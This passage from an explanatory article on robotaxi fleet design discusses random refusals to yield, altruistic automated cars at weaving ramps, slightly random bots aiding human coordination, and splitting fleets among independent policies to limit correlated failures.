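The law lets a car refuse to yield only where it has priority, such as on its turn at a four-way stop. A car that refused to stop for one pedestrian in five at a crosswalk would be breaking the law, and in California its operator could receive a notice of noncompliance each time. Even where a car has priority, drivers generally have a duty to avoid a crash if they can. After a collision, a company would struggle to defend the car's refusal to yield if the log showed that the choice was random.

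### Altruistic and selfish cars at a weaving ramp

Cars can also vary in their goals. Paul, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Based Evolutionary Dynamics for Mixed Autonomy Weaving Ramps*, simulated such a fleet on a stretch of motorway where an off-ramp closely follows an on-ramp, so cars joining and leaving have to cross. A driver going straight on in the lane beside the ramps can stay there and put up with the disruption, or bypass it by moving over a lane. In the cases they studied, too many drivers bypass when everyone is selfish, because each ignores the delay they cause others.

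The simulation has 1,000 vehicles. Each stays with some probability, which rises when staying costs less than bypassing and falls when it costs more, as in replicator dynamics. Human drivers count only their own delay. An automated car minimises

cos θ × own delay + sin θ × delay its choice adds to the total,

where θ is its altruism angle. At 0° the car is fully selfish, and at 90° it is fully altruistic.

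Adding altruistic cars reduces total delay only over a middle range of fleet share. In an invented example, 40 per cent of these drivers would stay if all were human, and total delay is lowest when 60 per cent stay. Until altruistic cars reach 40 per cent, they don't change total delay, because each one that stays slows the lane beside the ramps and a human driver leaves it. Between 40 and 60 per cent, all the human drivers are already bypassing, so each extra altruistic car that stays reduces total delay. Above 60 per cent, total delay is already at its minimum, and more altruistic cars make no difference.

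The phases come from an equilibrium model in *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026). In the model, a larger fleet never increases total delay, whereas Yi and Wei found that a few altruistic cars could slightly slow traffic across a whole road network. With human drivers only, the simulated share who bypassed was within 1 to 2 per cent of both the theory and a separate traffic simulation.

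During the first phase, human drivers take advantage of the altruistic cars without knowing that they exist. They respond only to how slow each lane is. Making the cars look alike therefore does not protect them from this kind of free-riding, although it does protect cars that yield at a junction.

Paul and colleagues then varied the altruism within the fleet. They compared four uniform fleets, with angles of 30°, 45°, 60° and 90°, with five mixtures of those angles, and all nine showed the same three phases. They also derived a formula for the uniform fleet that a mixed one resembles. Take the average of cos θ and the average of sin θ across the fleet, and let

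ρ = √(average cos² + average sin²),

where each average is squared after averaging. A mixed fleet with share α then has the effect of a uniform one with share

αρ / (1 − α + αρ).

If a fleet makes up half the traffic and is split equally between fully selfish and fully altruistic cars, both averages are 0.5, so ρ is 0.71. The matching uniform fleet has an angle of 45°, halfway between selfish and altruistic, and its share is 0.354/0.854, or 41 per cent. By this measure, dividing the fleet reduces its influence by about a sixth, because cars with different goals partly work against each other.

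The formula probably overstates the benefit of such an extreme mixture, which Paul and colleagues didn't simulate. It treats all vehicles as about equally likely to stay, but in a split fleet the altruistic cars would nearly always stay and the selfish ones would behave like human drivers. Only a quarter of all traffic would then be altruistic. With the invented thresholds above, a uniform half-altruistic fleet at 41 per cent would just be starting to reduce delay, while the split fleet would still have no effect.

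The mixed fleets spread costs among vehicles slightly more evenly than the fully altruistic fleet did. Paul and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every vehicle bears the same cost and close to 1 when one vehicle bears it all. It was about 0.014 for the fully altruistic fleet and 0.009 for the mixed ones. If the average cost were 100 seconds, two vehicles picked at random would differ by about 2.8 seconds on average in the first case and 1.8 in the second. Few passengers would notice, so fairness is a weak reason to vary a fleet at this ramp.

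In the simulation, when each car's view of the traffic was imprecise, cars that shared their observations came closer to the ideal result than cars that relied on their own latest reading. But after a sudden change in traffic, the pooled estimate could take hundreds of steps to catch up, because it gave old observations as much weight as new ones. When the cars gradually discounted old observations, they recovered within a few steps.

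### When a little randomness helps people coordinate

In the driver game, randomness deters people whose interests conflict with the fleet's. It can also help when everyone wants the same outcome but the group is stuck. Shirado and Christakis (2017) tested this in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, with 4,000 people in 230 online networks of 20 positions each. Each player chose one of three colours. The group had five minutes to reach a state where no two neighbours had the same colour, and everyone earned more the sooner that happened.

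Players could see only their neighbours' colours, so a group could get stuck with two neighbours still clashing even though every player had made the best choice for their own position. Someone then had to make a choice that looked worse to get the group moving again.

In most sessions, bots took three of the positions. They chose the colour that clashed least with their neighbours, but some chose at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. The table shows the share of groups that succeeded, which was 67 per cent for groups with no bots.

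| Where the bots were | Never random | 10% random | 30% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions with the most neighbours | 60% | 85% | 50% |
| Positions with the fewest neighbours | 50% | 65% | 70% |
| Positions chosen at random | 45% | 55% | 50% |

Only the slightly random bots in the best-connected positions made a statistically significant difference. Half of the groups with these bots finished within 103 seconds, compared with 232 seconds for human-only groups. These bots also changed how people played with one another, so that even players with no bot next to them got stuck less. Bots that never acted randomly kept groups stuck for longer, and bots that acted randomly 30 per cent of the time caused new clashes.

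Only one of the nine combinations clearly succeeded, and each had only 20 groups, so the support for randomness in general is modest. In seven of the nine, groups with bots succeeded less often than groups without them. *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents*, a later simulation study, reports a similar result for groups made up entirely of programs, which need some randomness to find a solution but never settle if there is too much.

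The experiment also bears on whether people would trust an unpredictable car. Its supplement, *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*, reports that people were less satisfied with neighbours who acted more randomly. They preferred the bots that never acted randomly, although the slightly random ones helped their group most. A slightly random fleet might therefore improve traffic but receive lower ratings. Another 340 people played with labelled bots. Their groups took longer, typically 153 seconds, but the difference wasn't significant.

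Two cars running the same policy can get stuck at a junction. If they arrive together, both may start, brake for each other and start again at the same moment. If each instead tosses a coin to decide whether to go, every attempt has an even chance of sending exactly one car, and after five attempts only 3 per cent of pairs are still stuck. This randomness adds a few seconds' delay, but nobody has to face a car that won't yield.

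### Dividing a fleet to limit shared failures

Random choices help little when every car misreads the same scene. If the software doesn't recognise a closed lane, a car that hesitates at random will still drive into it, only slightly later. In the San Francisco power cut, random delays would have spread out the cars' requests for help, but the remote staff would still have had to answer the same number of them.

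Separately developed policies can limit such failures. In the earlier example, 1,000 cars are at junctions where the lights have failed, a policy has a 1 per cent chance of getting these junctions wrong, and harm rises with the square of the number of stuck cars.

| Policies in the fleet | Chance that at least one fails | Cars stuck if one fails | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1,000 | 10,000 |
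| 2, independent | 2% | 500 | 5,050 |
| 10, independent | 9.6% | 100 | 1,090 |

Ten policies fail almost ten times as often, but each failure is a tenth of the size, so the average harm falls by nearly nine-tenths. Most of that benefit depends on the policies failing independently. If the correlation between their failures is 0.5, ten policies cause an average harm of about 5,500, which is more than two independent policies would cause. Ten versions of one company's software, trained on the same recordings, could easily have failures that correlated.

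No published experiment appears to have compared how often varied and uniform robotaxi fleets fail all at once. The 2025 studies of language models mainly measured how similar existing models' mistakes are, not how much deliberately mixing models would help.

Dividing a fleet among several policies also loses much of the benefit of sharing one. If Waymo had divided its 271 million driverless miles equally among ten policies, it would have about 27 million miles of evidence for each. Engineers would have to check every fix in ten systems, and first responders would have to learn how each one behaves.

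### Matching the variation to the harm

A mix of car brands can reduce shared failures even if people can easily tell the brands apart. One brand's cars may misread a closed lane that another's handle correctly. But if drivers can recognize a cautious company's cars, the mix doesn't protect those cars from drivers who push in.

| Harm | Variation most likely to help | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
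| Drivers push in where the car has priority | Refusals at random, or firm and yielding cars that look alike | Standoffs that delay passengers and bystanders |
| Drivers free-ride on altruistic cars | None; a larger and uniformly altruistic fleet works better | Altruistic cars bear more of the delay |
| Someone traps a car with cones or by standing in front of it | Almost none | The person loses very little if the attempt fails |
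| Copies block one another | A little randomness in timing | A few seconds of hesitation |
| Every car misreads the same situation | Separately developed policies, visible or not | Separate testing, fixes and training |

The man in Denver shows why random refusals can't deter everyone. If one Waymo in five drove away before he had placed his cones, he would lose a minute and could try the next car. His C is close to zero, so V/C is far above 1 and no refusal rate would make him stop. The operator would do better to fix the weakness in every car, for example by letting remote staff confirm that the cones don't mark a real closure. But a fix that lets every car drive past cones could also lead them all to drive into real work zones.
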